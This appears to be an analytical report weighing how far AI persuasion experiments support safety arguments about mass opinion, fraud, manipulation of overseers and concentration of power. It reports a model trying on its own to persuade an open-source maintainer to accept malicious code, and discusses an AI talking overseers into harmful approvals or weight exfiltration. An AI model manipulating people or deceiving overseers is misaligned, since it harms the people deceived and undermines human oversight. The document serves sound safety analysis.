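Comparing AI with people would be much easier. Since a human usually sends the first text, a campaign could randomly assign everyone who replies to either an AI or a trained volunteer, then survey both groups afterwards. About 280 completed surveys per group would be enough to detect an AI lead of 5.9 points, the same as its lead over the canvassers. The test would use voters who had not signed up for a study and would show whether AI's advantage persists when people can stop reading at any time.

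## How much weight safety arguments can put on the findings

The experiments are strong evidence that AI can change the minds of people who agree to chat with it. Arguments about the dangers of persuasive AI depend on this, but they also depend on things the experiments didn't test, such as whether AI can reach voters who aren't paid to read its messages, or talk an experienced engineer into a bad decision. Whether AI is more persuasive than people often matters less, because an AI that only matched an ordinary person could still be dangerous if it were cheap to use for mass influence or fraud.

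### What a lab result can show

A lab result supports a claim to the extent that the result is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that an AI could talk experienced safety staff into approving something harmful, and then learns that AI beat champion debaters in text chats. An AI with that ability would win such a contest perhaps 90% of the time. But an AI without it might also win, perhaps 60% of the time, because it can send 300 words at once to people who are paid to read them. With those numbers, the result multiplies the odds by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%), which raises the estimate from 10% to only about 14%.

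The same result is much better evidence for the modest claim that AI can out-argue a skilled person in a text chat with a stranger. If that claim were false, only a fluke or a serious error could have produced the result. Assuming a 2% chance of such a fluke or error, the result would raise the claim's probability from an initial 10% to 83%.

These percentages are invented, and people will disagree most about the 60%. Someone who thinks that only an AI that is very persuasive in general could beat world champions might put it at 10%, which would raise the estimate for the dangerous ability to 50%. The experiment with the limited AI is a reason to prefer a figure higher than 10%, since the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at their length and speed.

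Further wins in the same set-up add less evidence than they seem to. If an AI beats debaters because it writes faster, it will probably beat canvassers for the same reason, so multiplying the odds by 1.5 again for each new group of humans would count the same advantage more than once.

A loss for the AI would have been more informative. On the original figures, an AI with the dangerous ability would lose 10% of the time and an AI without it 40% of the time. A loss would therefore cut the estimated probability that the AI has the ability from 10% to under 3%. How reassuring that is depends on whether the researchers got the best performance out of the model. Linch argues that they often don't, partly because ethics rules limit what an AI may do to participants.

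### Swaying mass opinion

The argument that AI will let a few people sway mass opinion has four premises:

1. AI can change the opinions of people who read its messages or talk to it.
2. A small group can use it to reach a large part of the public.
3. The changes last until they matter, and rival campaigns don't cancel them out.
4. The group couldn't have achieved as much with advertisements, canvassers and other existing methods.

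The experiments strongly support the claim that AI can change opinions. They don't test whether AI can get people to engage in the first place, because researchers paid participants to take part. Low reply rates to campaign texts suggest that this is hard. Evidence on how long the changes last is mixed, since a small part of the effect lasted for months but most of it faded sooner. There is little research on what happens when campaigns compete.

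*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that advertisers, political campaigns and governments have long been refining persuasion. LLMs might add little if they can't improve on the best human messages. That objection is still strong for fixed messages, where AI has no clear lead over skilled writers, but weaker for conversation, where AI has beaten skilled people and campaigns could never afford to talk to everyone.

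A safety argument based on the number of conversations AI can hold doesn't depend on AI being more persuasive than people. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI moved it by 5.9 points more. Replacing canvassers with that AI would multiply the total change in opinion by about 1.9 if the number of conversations stayed the same. An AI only as persuasive as the canvassers would multiply it by 100 if it held 100 times as many conversations.

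Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue in their discussion that exposure can matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive each exposure is, because how often people see digital content varies far more. Evidence that millions of people will talk to a campaign's chatbot would therefore do much more to settle this argument than another contest between AI and experts.

Even successful mass persuasion could have good effects. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot that changed a million people's minds about pensions by accurately explaining the costs would have great influence but would not necessarily do harm. Hackenburg and colleagues add that AI persuasion should be compared with the political messages people would otherwise have seen, many of which are also selective or misleading.

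### Fraud and recruitment

The argument about fraud and extremist recruitment assumes that a shortage of labour limits criminals, because someone has to answer every person who replies to a scam message, sometimes for weeks. It also assumes that criminals can get a model to do this work, that the model can win people's trust, and that some of those people will then pay or join.

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers, and of extremist groups using it to expand recruitment. These reports show that people use AI for such purposes, but not how many victims or recruits it gained them.

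In the conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' sense of having learned a lot. A fraudster would benefit from both patterns, but the conversations were about policies such as pensions, and people may check claims more carefully when a stranger asks for their savings.

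Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on deception. The 16,000 participants played games in which they had an incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI. Gausen reports that AI was superhuman at extracting the secrets. These games resemble fraud more than policy debates do, although revealing a secret in a game does much less harm than revealing a bank password.

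Operators can also stop a model from revealing that it is an AI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports an AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed this close to 90% of the time. A single instruction never to disclose it cut the rate to under 5%.

The evidence on whether AI-written text can persuade people to hand over money is much weaker. People in the experiments signed petitions or gave away part of a £1 bonus, so nobody lost money they would miss. Average effects are also a poor guide to fraud, because a fraudster can profit from a handful of very trusting people, while a political campaign needs to shift many people a little.

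AI could be useful to a fraudster even if it were less persuasive than a person, because its labour could be cheap. Suppose a gang texts a million people, 1% reply, and 1% of those pay £1,000. The gang collects £100,000 from 100 victims but has to handle 10,000 conversations. If each worker manages 20 a day for £100, wages come to £50,000, which leaves £50,000. An AI that convinced half as many victims would collect £50,000 with no wages to pay, and its running costs could be very low. The gang could then text ten million people without hiring anyone.

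Extremist recruitment may depend more on persuasive skill than scams do, because joining a group usually involves more than sending one payment, and a recruiter may have to keep someone's trust for months. The conspiracy experiments show that AI can raise belief in false claims, but none of them measured whether participants joined an extremist group.

### Talking overseers into bad decisions

People who worry about AI systems with bad goals have a different reason to care about persuasion. Tadepalli describes the concern: before an AI can act in the world on its own, it could convince people to act for it. Gausen calls influence over a person a critical juncture in other risks, such as a model escaping with a copy of its own weights. The argument has these premises:

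1. An AI has goals that its developers didn't intend, and it tries to achieve them by influencing people.
2. It talks to people who can approve something important, such as a change to security settings.
3. It can change their decision despite their knowledge and suspicion.
4. Nobody else catches the mistake in time.

In most persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue, so the results don't show whether an AI would try to persuade people on its own. Some evidence that it might comes from a cybersecurity test in summer 2026, in which, according to AISI, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, though AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.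 The maintainer noticed and refused, according to Check Point's *Three AI security disclosures, fourteen days*.

That incident supports the premise that an AI might try to manipulate someone to complete a task. It also shows an informed person resisting, but one case is weak evidence of how often others would.

The experiments offer only indirect evidence that an AI could change an expert's decision. An AI that is better than a champion debater at persuading strangers might still fail to persuade the debater. None of the studies sampled auditors, security engineers or managers at AI companies making decisions within their own expertise. These people can check logs, ask colleagues and postpone a decision, and they may expect deception. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over people was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, but those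 participants were still members of the public.

Other differences make overseers easier to influence than voters. An overseer's job is to read what the AI writes, so the AI has little trouble getting attention, a problem that severely limits political chatbots. The AI may also supply most of the information the overseer relies on, so it could mislead by leaving out one failed test, without arguing for anything.

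Overseers may also work with the same system for months, and it is unclear whether this would make them more trusting or more careful. Quiz takers who caught Claude giving wrong advice followed it less afterwards. The closest evidence on relationships is a month-long AISI trial with 3,500 people, which Gausen also describes. Participants sought more of the AI's company even as they enjoyed it less, and grew most attached to versions that were moderately relationship-seeking. But the trial studied companionship and attachment, so it doesn't show that an attached person would approve a bad decision at work.

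It is also unclear how persuasive the AI would have to be to be dangerous. Suppose each attempt to talk an overseer into something harmful has a 1% chance of success. If attempts were independent and failures had no consequences, the AI would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries. But if overseers reported 20% of failed attempts, and the first report ended the AI's access, its chance of ever succeeding would be about 5%. The danger in this example depends heavily on whether people report odd requests, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how the AI compares with human persuaders.

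If AI is more persuasive than humans, that would matter in one common situation, when a manager has to choose between an AI's recommendation and a human colleague's argument against it. This resembles the contests in the experiments, and an AI that could produce ten plausible reasons in a second would have an advantage. If the results for the limited AI carry over, a rule that both sides submit one page and the manager decides the next day would remove much of that advantage.

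Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, considers superhuman manipulation a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. "Superhuman" here means substantially better than the most gifted politicians and diplomats, and doesn't require anything like hypnosis. Current experiments can't confirm that such an ability is coming. In a note added to the article, Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

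### Concentrating power

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich companies, campaigns and governments might get better systems than their rivals. Even if everyone had the same systems, the companies that supply them could decide which positions the systems can be used to argue for.

AI persuasion could give a group lasting power only if it is effective enough to change who wins, rivals have no good substitute, and the winners can make their influence last. The experiments support only the first condition, and only partly, because an advantage in a 14-minute chat may not decide an election or a lobbying campaign. They don't measure who has access to which models or whether rivals can respond.

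Whether AI is more persuasive than people matters more to this argument than to the others. An AI that only matches human canvassers would mainly save on wages for an organisation that can already afford a thousand of them, but it would give a small charity that could never afford canvassers a new way to persuade people. Cheap AI that is only as persuasive as people could therefore spread influence more widely, as Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest. An AI that is much more persuasive than any person, and available only to a few, would concentrate influence instead.

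The gap between the best restricted model and the best freely available one matters more than the gap between AI and people. Gausen reports that AISI used further training to make small open models as persuasive as leading ones. If outsiders can do the same, it will be harder for a few rich users to keep the advantage to themselves, but easier for criminals to get it.

Further training of open models does less to limit the suppliers of AI assistants, because most people will use whatever assistant comes with their phone or search engine. Its owner could slightly slant millions of answers. The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues found that hidden arguments about one policy had little effect, but an assistant could slant its answers on many subjects for years.

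### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

AI developers have run their own tests, and the most detailed are Google DeepMind's, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. It separates the harm of being manipulated, whatever the result, from the harm in what the person then believes or does. Researchers can look for the first kind in the model's messages, but they need human participants to measure the second.

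The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. Some chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, and the rest read cards that also favoured one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques in some chats. In the others, they gave it a hidden goal but no such techniques, and told it not to deceive people or invent information.

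Another LLM searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only the hidden goal. But the two models' effects on policy opinions did not differ significantly, and both changed opinions more than the cards did.

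Results in the other subjects were less uniform. On investments, both versions did better than the cards at getting people to switch sides and to stake a small bonus on their choice, and the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held. On supplements, the version with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening views. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict how well it succeeds.

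Results also varied by technique. Conversations that appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those that maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings were more likely to. None of the techniques was significantly associated with behaviour. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The conclusion is reasonable as a warning to people who design tests, but the evidence for it is narrower than the size of the study suggests. The researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations, so the investment and supplement results can't directly link the frequency of those techniques to success. They also counted any change towards the model's goal as success, even when it came from good arguments, so a model with few manipulative replies may have done well by persuading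 people honestly.

In safety testing, a low count of manipulative phrases doesn't mean a model has little influence. A developer could train a model to stop using guilt and fear and find that it changed just as many minds. That would be a problem only if its remaining arguments were dishonest.

AI was most effective on the subject of investment, so those results are also relevant to fraud. But participants believed they were testing an investment platform, and the bonus they risked was only £1, $1 or 180 rupees. The study compared AI with cards, so it doesn't show whether a human salesperson would have done better. Results from India also differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from British and American panels may not apply everywhere.

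### OpenAI's rankings against Reddit users

In OpenAI's older tests, models wrote replies like those on r/ChangeMyView, and contractors rated them against human replies. GPT-4o placed at about the 78th percentile of the human replies, according to Linch, who cites OpenAI's o1 system card.

A percentile ranks an AI's arguments against human ones but doesn't measure how many people change their minds. In the covert Zurich experiment on Reddit, only 3% of human comments earned a delta, the mark users give to a comment that changed their view. If the 78th-percentile comment in such a group persuades nobody, an AI can match it without persuading anyone. In addition, the contractors rated how persuasive the arguments seemed, which is a weak guide to whether they would change minds.

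Linch puts the AI in the covert experiment at the 98th percentile and treats the gap between that and OpenAI's result as a sign that OpenAI's test understated what models can do. That may be right, but the covert experiment also used the best of 16 drafts, included made-up life stories, and measured persuasion by deltas instead of ratings. Any of these could have produced the higher rank.

### Safety frameworks and the law

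Developers publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. They treated persuasion differently in the frameworks they published in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic left it out of the commitments in its October 2024 policy because it considered persuasion too poorly understood. OpenAI stopped tracking it in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and relied instead on usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

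Safety frameworks can change quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model crosses that threshold if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover and exploit new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems largely on its own.

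A comparable threshold for persuasion would have to specify the people, the decision and the conditions. For example, it might be whether a model can get trained security staff to hand over passwords in a realistic test lasting several weeks. We can't infer from an average lead of 4.6 points over debaters whether a model would meet such a threshold.

The EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Researchers can't ethically harm participants that badly, so they can measure only small, safe changes, and a regulator must then judge whether the same model could cause significant harm.

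### The Forethought estimate and AISI's reading

In October 2026, Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimated that AI's persuasive ability was between that of the median person and the median professional. AISI stated in its December summary that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. These claims mostly describe different abilities, so they conflict less than they appear to.

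Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships, directing people's attention, deceiving them and starting movements. By that definition, a salesperson who gets a meeting with a reluctant customer is already showing persuasive skill. AISI uses the term for a specific task, and its researchers have run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, so there is much better evidence for the narrower claim.

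In December, Linch placed mid-2026 models between expert and peak human level in persuasiveness in lab settings, but still between the median person and the median professional in the real world. Linch cites the lack of visible effects, and notes that fields that depend on persuasion seem to have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work. If AI were already as good as professionals at most of their tasks, adoption should look more like it does in software engineering.

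Slow adoption of AI in sales is some evidence against its persuasiveness, but it has other explanations. Much selling happens by phone or in person, customers may want someone to hold responsible, and a company may not trust a chatbot to make promises on its behalf. So an AI could persuade very well in text and still be a poor replacement for a sales team.

Under Bayes' rule, the lab results and the lack of visible effects can roughly cancel out. Suppose the initial estimate that AI can sway the public on a large scale is again 10%. The win over debaters multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the chance of seeing no clear effects by now is 50% when AI has this ability and 95% when it doesn't, their absence multiplies the odds by 0.53. The final estimate is about 8%.

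That calculation suits the argument about mass opinion, but it would be a mistake to apply it unchanged to overseers, because they have to read the AI's output, while voters can ignore it. A reader could therefore accept Linch's low estimate for the real world and still worry about overseers, or accept AISI's claim about experts and doubt that chatbots will decide elections.

The table shows how much weight each argument can put on the persuasion studies. A low weight means that these studies provide little evidence about the danger, not that the danger is small.

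| Argument | Most relevant finding | Weight | Must AI beat people? | Missing study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few actors sway mass opinion | AI moves opinion among people who agree to chat | High for the ability to persuade, low for a mass effect | No, if it is cheap and people will talk to it | A field experiment that measures everyone a campaign targets, including those who never reply |
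| Fraud and recruitment become more effective | People rarely notice false claims in a chat, and AI can increase small payments | Moderate for winning trust, low for large losses or joining a group | No, if a lack of staff limits the criminals | A simulated scam lasting weeks, run by AI or trained people against staff who have agreed to surprise tests |
| AI talks overseers into bad decisions | AI beats experts at persuading strangers in short chats | Low | Only when a person argues the other side | A trial lasting months in which real auditors sometimes receive bad advice from an AI or a colleague |
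| Control of persuasive AI concentrates power | AI beats the professionals whom campaigns could hire | Low to moderate | Often, because cheap parity may help small groups more | A contest between campaigns with unequal models, and a long test of an assistant with slanted answers |
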